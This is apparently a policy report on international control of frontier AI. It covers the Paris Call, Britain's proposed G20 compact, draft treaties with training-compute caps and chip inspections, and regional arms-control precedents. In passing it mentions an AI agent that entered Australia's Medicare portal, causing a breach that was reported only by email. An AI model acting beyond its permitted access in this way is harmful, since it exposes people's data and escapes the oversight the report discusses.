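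CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that helped organise the campaign for red lines, responded that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc added that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism seems fair. If evaluators tested a model under the new framework and found that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they might share the result with governments, but the declaration would not require anyone to stop the release. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French government's announcement. BetaKit questioned how effective the promises could be without the United States and China.

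Some campaigners were less critical. AI Safety Connect, which had joined CeSIA in September to demand limits on recursive self-improvement, endorsed the Paris Call. It may have seen common evaluations as a foundation for limits, since governments could not enforce a risk threshold if their evaluators disagreed about how to measure the risk.

Official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ in wording. The Élysée's copy includes verification in its list of areas that need immediate results, but the copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website does not. Governments can leave this difference unresolved in a political declaration. Negotiators of a treaty would have had to settle it, because a duty to accept verification could mean letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

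### What the two declarations would need to become mandates

Neither the September call nor the Paris Call is legally binding. The September call has broader support, and its signatories at launch came from every inhabited region except Latin America and the Pacific islands. Fewer governments back the Paris Call, but its supporters include several of the companies that would have to change their behaviour, and its promises are more precise.

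To turn the September call into a mandate, its supporters would have to decide to create an institution instead of promising to explore one. One of them would have to host the talks, set a date and propose voting rules. The decision might be one sentence: "We will meet in Oslo in June 2027 to negotiate a binding agreement on an agency that verifies tests of frontier models." Governments would then have to accept or decline, as with Axworthy's invitation on landmines.

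The Paris Call includes both states and companies, but only the states could negotiate its promises into treaty duties. They would first have to separate what they can promise one another from what they must require of developers by law. Incident reporting would be the easiest subject to begin with. A treaty could oblige each member to make its developers report serious incidents within a set time, such as three days, and to pass the reports on to any country affected. If the United States had belonged to such a treaty, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach within days of OpenAI discovering it, rather than through an email to a public address.

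Neither group has endorsed a cap on training, so adding one would change the substance of their commitments as well as the form. If Norway and Finland added a cap to their call, some governments might withdraw their support. Canada and Germany have AI industries to consider, and several others depend on American protection or investment. OpenAI and Anthropic would be very unlikely to sign a version of the Paris Call that forbade their next models, regardless of what their chief executives say about the danger.

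Austria's tactic offers a way around this. One government could publish its own pledge to work for a binding limit on training and invite others to endorse it, without reopening either declaration. The existing supporters would lose nothing, and campaigners would learn how many governments want a binding limit. If only five endorsed it, that would be discouraging, but it would be better to know before organizing a conference.

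### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

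Neither body can negotiate a treaty. The panel may not recommend particular policies, the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, and both must exclude military AI. They could still lay the groundwork for a mandate to negotiate one, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did. It published its first report in 1990, and that December the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate treaty, which governments adopted in May 1992. They agreed so quickly partly because the treaty left out binding limits on emissions, which the United States opposed.

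An AI panel would struggle to have the same effect. Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air without anyone's permission, whereas a few companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. The Assembly has at least shown that it will act on AI over American objections. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But that vote only appointed experts, and many of the 117 governments might have abstained from a vote to open negotiations on a cap.

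In November, Guterres appealed for a common framework. As of early December, no government is known to have responded by proposing a General Assembly resolution to start treaty negotiations on frontier AI.

### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain, which did not sign the September call at its launch, has proposed the most ambitious follow-up so far. In his speech to the General Assembly that month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and five of those countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) were among the first signatories of the September call.

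Burnham named the plan on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he proposed: humans could intervene when an AI system goes wrong, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would assess the companies' precautions, and AI would serve the public in fields such as medicine. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

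Most of this repeats the two declarations. The British plan does not aim to halt AI development, and it is still a proposal by one government, as Al Bayan pointed out. Unlike the September call, it has a date and a host, but the date is for political agreement. Any treaty would have to come later.

The last British presidency of the G20, in 2009, gives some idea of what the compact could achieve. Gordon Brown brought the leaders to London during the financial crisis, and they created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate bank regulation. Its charter creates no legal obligations. Members agree on standards and apply them through their own laws and regulators. A similar board for AI could help with testing and incident reports. However, the leaders who met in 2009 had all just seen banks collapse or trade shrink, and the American government wanted new financial rules, whereas in 2026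 it opposes international regulation of AI.

Burnham would need American and Chinese approval for a G20 agreement, according to Politico's reporting in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. People familiar with the British discussions expected him to begin private talks but avoid any substantial step in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump. One of them described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) used the same phrase for Britain's plan on 4 December.

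On that day King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles for AI. One principle is that those who develop or deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. Google DeepMind attended, although Google had not signed the Paris Call. But The National noted that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so their supporters risk little.

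If the United States or China refuses to agree, Britain will have to choose between a G20 compact and a coalition of the willing. Within the G20, either country could reduce the four safeguards to vague encouragement. A coalition could adopt stricter rules without those two countries, and could invite countries outside the G20, such as Norway, Singapore and Kenya. If the United States refused, Britain would be proposing tests and reporting duties for mostly American companies against the wishes of a government with which it shares intelligence every day.

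## Writing a model treaty

The September call for control and the Paris Call both left unanswered questions that a treaty would have to settle. Few foreign ministries have staff who could draft a limit on AI training, but outside experts can draft one for them in a model treaty, a full draft that shows what an agreement could contain before official negotiations begin.

Writing a model treaty is one way to answer officials who say that a restriction could never work. It also exposes technical gaps early, because the drafters have to decide what counts as a training run or who may enter a data centre. A friendly government can then propose the text instead of drafting its own. Other delegations then tend to argue about that text, which gives the drafters some influence over what the talks cover.

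### What became of two earlier drafts

In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. It set out how states would abolish nuclear weapons, in response to critics who dismissed abolition as a slogan. Nuclear-armed states would take their weapons off alert, withdraw them, dismantle them and place the nuclear material under international control, in five phases over about fifteen years. A new agency would inspect the process. The UN circulated the text that November at Costa Rica's request, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an updated version ten years later. In 2008 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called it "a good point of departure" for negotiations.

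The treaty that states adopted in 2017 forbids roughly the same acts as the model, from developing and testing nuclear weapons to threatening to use them. The negotiators may not have taken the list from the model, since both texts resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2017 treaty omits almost all of the model's provisions for carrying out disarmament, including the five phases and a dedicated agency. A nuclear-armed state that joins must agree on a plan for destroying its weapons, and the members will choose later who verifies it. The nuclear-armed states, the only ones that needed the omitted provisions, had stayed out of the talks.

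The Arms Trade Treaty also began outside government. Former Costa Rican president Óscar Arias and other Nobel peace laureates proposed a code of conduct for arms sales in 1997. Lawyers and campaign groups turned it into a draft convention over the next few years. In 2006 Costa Rica, Britain and five other governments sponsored the resolution that brought the idea to the UN.

The adopted treaty kept the central idea of the campaigners' draft, that a government must consider how a buyer will use weapons before it lets a company export them, but negotiators weakened the test. The draft required a government to refuse a sale if it knew, or ought to have known, that the buyer was likely to use the weapons for serious abuses. The adopted treaty bans a sale outright only if the government actually knows that the buyer would use them for the worst crimes, such as genocide. In other cases, the government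 weighs the risks and refuses if it finds an "overriding" one. It could therefore approve rifles for a police force that has shot protesters if it decided that the risk was not overriding. The treaty also has looser rules for ammunition and parts than for complete weapons.

In both cases the basic prohibition lasted better than the details that would have made it strict, though two cases prove little. Losing such details would be serious for an AI treaty, because a cap on training depends on strict verification. Austria's landmine draft had an easier path than either of these texts because the government that wrote it also helped lead the talks.

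### Three drafts for AI

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while at the AI company Conjecture. It has fourteen short articles and leaves many of the hard questions to later talks. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 is much more detailed and includes a commentary on each article. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still describes fifteen articles.

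The third draft, the agreement for middle powers, is also from 2025. It focuses on putting pressure on outsiders and leaves members to take the technical rules from another text.

| Drafting choice | Global compute cap, 2023 | MIRI agreement, 2025 | Middle-power agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Developing, possessing or using AI above the cap, and human-level AI or superintelligence of any size (Article II) | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and work that materially advances toward it (Article I) | Dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of verification |
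| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ (Article II) | Ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for post-training; approval needed above 10²² (Articles II and IV) | A series of red lines, each with a set response |
| Parties | Any state; in force after two ratifications (Article XIII) | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China (Article III) | Any state; in force once members have 20% of world GDP and population |
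| Verification | States report their own chips and negotiate inspections later (Article V) | Registers of chips, on-site monitoring, interviews with researchers, inspections at short notice (Articles V–X) | From a partner text, such as Articles IV–IX of the MIRI agreement |
| Decisions | Yearly conference; states negotiate an agency later (Articles VI and X) | Council of two states, each with a veto, above a technical body (Article III) | Members respond together, on terms they fix in advance |
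| Exceptions | None to the cap | Safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other approved uses (Article IV) | From the partner text |
| Amendment | Yearly review of the cap, which the future agency could adjust (Articles III and VI) | The technical body can change limits for 30 days; the council approves lasting changes (Articles III and XIV) | Technical limits change with the partner text |

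### Defining the prohibited act

Miotti's draft bans human-level AI, which it defines as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a model already on sale fits that definition. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for.

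Under the draft treaty, a developer that exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors who find an illegal run therefore don't have to prove the developer's intent. This closes the kind of loophole that the words "primarily designed" left in the old landmine rules.

Drafters also have to decide what happens to existing models. Miotti would forbid anyone to possess or use a system above the cap, so GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have become illegal when the treaty took effect. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, and no government could find every copy. The MIRI agreement therefore lets people keep using them and restricts only further training.

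### Setting the threshold

Under the MIRI agreement, a developer needs no permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspectors and wait for approval. Above 10²⁴, the run is illegal. Post-training, which continues from a finished model, is illegal above 10²³, and any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Without that rule, a company could download DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and lawfully add almost a third more training.

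A treaty must also define its unit of compute carefully. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and they work faster when the numbers are shorter. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could claim that it had used hardly any FLOP. The MIRI agreement counts every operation in whatever format the developer uses, or the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count.

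The agreement also limits unmonitored hardware. An owner may keep chips outside declared facilities as long as their combined computing power does not exceed that of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit.

The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together, because a large training run takes much longer on a small number of chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the chip's top speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. At that rate, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take 16 chips about 63 million seconds, or 731 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would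 take just under 12 days.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run without approval | 10²² | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| Largest lawful post-training run | 10²³ | 73 days | 28 hours |
| Largest lawful training run | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years | 35 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 years | 234 days |
| Grok 4 (outside estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 16 years |

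With 16-bit numbers, every time in the table would double. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is one of the larger models for which outsiders have estimated the training compute. Its training run was about 500 times as large as the largest run the agreement would permit. Frontier developers have far more than 1,000 chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete the Grok 4 run in about two months. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to be at the site before the run began.

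The 16-chip limit looks sensible by this arithmetic, since hardly anyone would wait two years for a model that a competitor could train in days. A hidden group of 1,000 chips is more worrying. It would have cost about $31 million in 2025, which a wealthy company or a small government could afford, and within a year it could complete a training run larger than GPT-4's. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Negotiators would therefore need to know much more about finding medium-sized sites before relying on the cap.

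An owner could also spread 1,000 chips across 63 buildings, with no more than 16 in each. The agreement forbids owners from networking these groups of chips or moving them to evade monitoring. It bans research into methods for training a model across many unmonitored sites.

### Who is bound, and who checks

Each member would have to apply the treaty to its own companies, but one company's work can span several jurisdictions. A firm in one country might employ an engineer in a second who operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues would make each of the three states responsible for stopping its own part of any forbidden research, so that none can shift responsibility to the others.

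Taiwan probably could not sign the model treaty, so the drafters suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by that treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Miotti's draft would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Norway and Finland alone could bring it into force, but it would then restrain no frontier developer. The draft would require its parties to report the locations of their large groups of chips, protect whistleblowers, and test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run or withdrawing a model from use. The parties would still have to negotiate the rules for outside inspections.

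The MIRI agreement gives members 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would send the agreement's technical body a new register of the chips at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where these exist. Inspectors would be present at the sites because remote monitoring is not yet secure enough. The drafters think that secure devices built into the chips could take another two to five years to develop. In the meantime, inspectors could require slow cables between chips, which carry enough data to run a finished model but not to train a large one.

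If a government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI agreement instead requires the consent of every council member, and the only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters also rely on the two countries' intelligence services to watch each other, and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. But satellites cannot show what a chip is computing, so the veto weakens the agreement in the two countries where it matters most.

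### A council of two or a council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the MIRI text. It has the same training limits but is governed differently. All members meet at least once a year in a conference where each has one vote. They elect ten members of a fifteen-seat council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. A simple majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, and no member has a veto.

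The difference would affect ordinary users. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. Under the agreement with a council of two, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the university's data centre and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. Under the fifteen-seat version, the university would apply to an international agency and could begin if it heard nothing for 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline. The agency would also keep the details of the run confidential unless it found a violation, whereas under the council of two, the technical body would have to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing.

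### Exceptions and amendments

Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body may exempt activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even if they use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objects. These exemptions make the treaty easier to accept, but they create work for inspectors. A company could describe a general-purpose model that answers medical questions as medical technology, and inspectors would have to examine its training data to check the claim.

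The cap also covers military systems, but armed forces could negotiate less intrusive inspections of sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair.

Amendment is usually the slowest part of a treaty, because an amendment ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. A threshold for AI can be out of date within a year, so the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which the council would have to approve it. Similarly, members of the ozone treaty can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds them all.

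The MIRI agreement goes much further than the ozone treaty by letting its council amend any article with immediate effect. If the council still consisted of only the United States and China, they could rewrite the obligations of every other member. The other members could send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Few parliaments would ratify a treaty that two foreign governments could change without asking them.

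### Thresholds that age

A fixed limit on compute allows more capable models every year, because researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. Miotti proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. If the trend has held, a training run of that size in late 2026 can match one that used 27 times as much compute in 2023, which is more than GPT-4 used. MIRI chose the same limit in 2025, when it already allowed models that would have taken about nine times as much compute in 2023.

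After a little over four more years of such progress, a run of 10²² FLOP would do what a run of 10²⁴ does now. Anyone with 16 H100s could complete it in a week without telling an inspector. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute to about a seventh on its own, by the estimate the drafters use.

Both drafts allow for lower thresholds later, and Scher and colleagues also want to slow the progress itself by restricting research. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials would test the finished models to see whether the limits needed to change. This is better than a yearly conference, but it depends on a council willing to act. Every reduction would outlaw a project that had been legal, and either council member could veto the change.

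Lower thresholds would not help with models that already exist. Newer models can do better on hard problems by computing for longer while answering, which a limit on training does not count. The drafters acknowledge this, but in August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so monitoring could concentrate on training. They warned that if models could do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would also need controls on use, which would be more invasive. A year later, campaigners and Anthropic's chief executive were both proposing limits on AI systems that help build their successors. Anyone revising the agreement now would probably have to add controls on use.

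### The ban on research

Restrictions on research would apply to people who have never trained a frontier model. Suppose a doctoral student discovers how to train language models with a tenth of the usual compute. The MIRI agreement could bar her from publishing the method, and her professor from teaching it or funding more work on it. It would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Officials from the United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

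The drafters agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a cap on compute cannot hold if algorithms keep improving, because governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They would not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models. They also think the number of people to watch is manageable, estimating that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work.

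Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. But American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Machine learning would also be harder to keep secret than bomb design, since about 70,000 people attend its main conferences and millions have taken courses in it. The logic of the reply is sound, because a cap without any limit on research would weaken every year. But limiting research means that a treaty aimed at a few companies would also restrict universities in every member state.

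### Two states in charge

A council of the United States and China would also put off many of the governments a coalition needs. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, wants developing countries to have a larger part in writing the rules, but it would have to accept rules that two foreign powers interpret, enforce and amend.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. They expect other powerful states to bargain for seats on the council, which could admit more members. They also accept that neither government wanted such an agreement in 2025, so they describe a gradual path to it. The two governments would start with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels for officials and tell each other in advance about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump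 and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit as an early step on that path.

Their reply is persuasive if Washington and Beijing lead the process, but it is of little help to a coalition that starts without them. Norway or Kenya could not propose the MIRI agreement as it stands, because its council would have no members and nobody could approve a training run above 10²² FLOP. They could keep the definitions, thresholds and chip registers, and replace the council with an elected one like that of the fifteen-seat version. They would also have to decide whether to reserve seats for the United States and China. Reserved seats would make it easier for the two countries to join later, but if those seats carried vetoes, the two could block decisions that the founders had been making without them.

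## Spreading support region by region

Governments that start a coalition without the United States and China often begin with their neighbours, who tend to face the same dangers. If an AI agent shut down Kenya's mobile payments, traders in Uganda could lose money the same afternoon, and the two governments already meet in the East African Community. Pakistan and Belarus used similar reasoning in a November 2026 UN resolution on conventional weapons. In it, they argued that most threats to peace since the Cold War arise between states in the same region, so governments should control arms mainly at the regional level.

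A committee of the General Assembly approved the resolution by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against. India's delegate objected that one passage "assumes that the security concerns of States politely stop at their regional borders", according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). The objection applies even more strongly to frontier AI, which can act far outside its developer's region. For example, the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal belonged to a company in California.

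A regional text can be easier to negotiate than a global one because there are fewer delegations, they often share a language and a secretariat, and the great powers do not take part. Regional support also adds votes in the UN General Assembly, where Africa has 54 seats, Latin America and the Caribbean have 33, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11. If all three voted together, they would have 98 of the 193 seats, a bare majority.

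### How Latin America banned nuclear weapons

In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba nearly started a nuclear war in Latin America between two outside powers. Six months later, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they would seek a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature on 14 February 1967. Its members may not make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory.

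A single unwilling government could have kept the treaty from taking effect. Every state in the region had to ratify it and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Every outside country with territory there had to ratify a first protocol, and every nuclear power had to ratify a second.

The negotiators therefore let any state waive these conditions for itself when it ratified. Mexico did so, and when El Salvador followed in April 1968, the treaty bound them both. By 1969 eleven states had waived the conditions, enough to set up the treaty's own agency. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither used the waiver, so the treaty did not yet bind them. Argentina signed without ratifying.

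Brazil and Argentina were the two countries in the region most capable of building a bomb, and both developed ways to enrich uranium without international inspection. They fully joined the treaty only in 1994, as did Chile. By then Brazil and Argentina had returned to civilian rule and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Their reconciliation probably mattered more than having a treaty to join. Cuba became the last of the 33 members in 2002, 34 years after Mexico and El Salvador became the first.

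The two protocols required less of outside states than disarmament would have. The first commits Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories in the region. The second commits the five recognised nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. All five had ratified the second protocol by 1979, some with conditions. The United States, for example, said it would reconsider its commitment to any member that attacked with a nuclear power's help.

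### Four more zones, and the places they left out

| Region | Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Tlatelolco | 1967 | 1968, for the first two states | 33 |
| South Pacific | Rarotonga | 1985 | 1986 | 13 |
| Southeast Asia | Bangkok | 1995 | 1997 | 10 original members |
| Africa | Pelindaba | 1996 | 2009 | More than 40 |
| Central Asia | Semipalatinsk | 2006 | 2009 | 5 |

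Regional talks were sometimes slow. The five Central Asian states took nine years to get from a joint declaration to a signed treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone. African leaders called for their own zone in 1964, but South Africa later built six nuclear bombs in secret, and African governments could complete the treaty only after South Africa had dismantled them. It then took thirteen years to get the 28th ratification, which the treaty needed to enter into force.

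Nuclear powers also became less cooperative. The United States signed the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, but the Senate has not approved them. For more than 25 years, no nuclear power signed the Southeast Asian protocol, partly because that zone extends far out to sea, where their submarines and warships sail.

None of the zones includes a country that has nuclear weapons. They do not stop submarines from carrying missiles across the high seas, and the South Pacific treaty lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships that may have nuclear weapons on board. The Middle East, where Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons, has no zone. The General Assembly voted for one by 173 to 3 in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), but Israel would have to agree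 to it.

Regional nuclear-weapon-free zones helped the campaign for a global ban. Most of the 122 states that voted to adopt the nuclear weapons ban treaty in 2017 belonged to one. These governments had already renounced nuclear weapons, so they could vote for the treaty without changing their policies much.

### Autonomous weapons: from Geneva to the regions

The treaty effort on autonomous weapons is further along than any other on a particular use of AI. It began in 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty on inhumane weapons, agreed to discuss them. They held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal group of government experts.

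Because the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, one government can use up a whole meeting. In November 2023, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure and the parties lost more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The parties then allowed the experts to work on possible elements of an agreement until 2026, but not to negotiate one. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

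Governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons gathered support in their own regions. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference in Belén. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states took part, and their communiqué called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. That September the Caribbean Community, CARICOM, issued its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago. The West African bloc ECOWAS followed in April 2024 at a conference in Freetown, Sierra Leone.

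These conferences reached governments that the weapons talks in Geneva did not. About a third of UN members do not belong to the Convention, and many small states that do belong cannot spare a specialist for weeks of talks. At a regional conference, their officials could question the Red Cross and campaigners directly and go home with a position their neighbours shared.

### Four years of votes

Austria and other supporters also raised the subject in the General Assembly, which votes on such resolutions first in its disarmament committee and then in plenary.

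| Year | What the resolution sought | Committee: for, against, abstained | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161, 3, 13 | 166 in favour |
| 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | 164 in favour, 6 against, 7 abstentions |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163, 5, 9 | Vote due in December |

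The figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and other records of the votes.

The committee count was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023, so the regional declarations do not seem to have added many votes. But the supporters stayed even as the requests grew from a report to negotiations.

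Small changes in the totals can also have mundane causes. In 2024, the number in favour rose from 161 to 166 between the two votes because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes in the second, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. A campaign that relies on regional blocs has to make sure their delegates are present and have instructions.

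The votes against matter more for frontier AI. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that on 29 October 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus opposed the resolution, and China abstained. The 163 states that wanted negotiations therefore included neither of the two frontier states, the United States and China. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told the newspaper that China is deliberately ambiguous and favours a binding agreement only once conditions are ripe.

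The United States has become more hostile to any UN role in governing AI. In 2024 it voted for a resolution on military uses of AI in general, and in 2025 it voted against the next one. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes its argument that deciding AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The First Committee still approved that resolution by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A second resolution, on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Support shrinks when a resolution gets closer to the weapons that the great powers and their allies depend on.

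### What the parties decided in November 2026

By then the experts had a draft list of possible treaty elements, which the Netherlands, as chair of the group, had been revising since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the list was good enough to start negotiations. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, 66 of them parties to the Convention, according to a Stop Killer Robots (2026) briefing.

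Agreement required concessions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that during consultations early in the year, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft. Predictability matters because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot know whether the attack is lawful. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, with a definition of autonomous weapons that nearly 130 countries accepted, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

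The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had recommended that governments agree to a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. Algeria, speaking for the African states, and Brazil, now speaking for 47 countries, had called for binding rules.

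The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The experts have two years to develop an "instrument", diplomats' term for any formal text, and to recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners told the Los Angeles Times that governments had put the problem off for another two years.

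The experts may now write an agreement rather than just a list of elements. But if they recommend a binding protocol in 2028, the parties will still have to accept it by consensus, and it will take effect only six months after 20 states have consented to be bound. The earliest it could take effect is therefore about 2029, sixteen years after the parties first took up the subject. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had asked for a treaty by 2026.

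The 163 states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over landmines, and the Red Cross has urged them to act on their vote somehow. They have hesitated, perhaps because a treaty without the main military powers would not restrict the most advanced weapons. Three of the seven governments that proposed negotiations in Geneva were Latin American, but none was African or Caribbean. A regional declaration had committed many governments to a position but had not made them willing to lead.

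### What regional bodies have adopted on AI

Most regions have so far adopted strategies and guidelines on AI in general. No regional body is known to have adopted a binding limit on frontier training by the start of December 2026.

| Body | Binding rules | Voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Code of practice for general-purpose models, 2025 |
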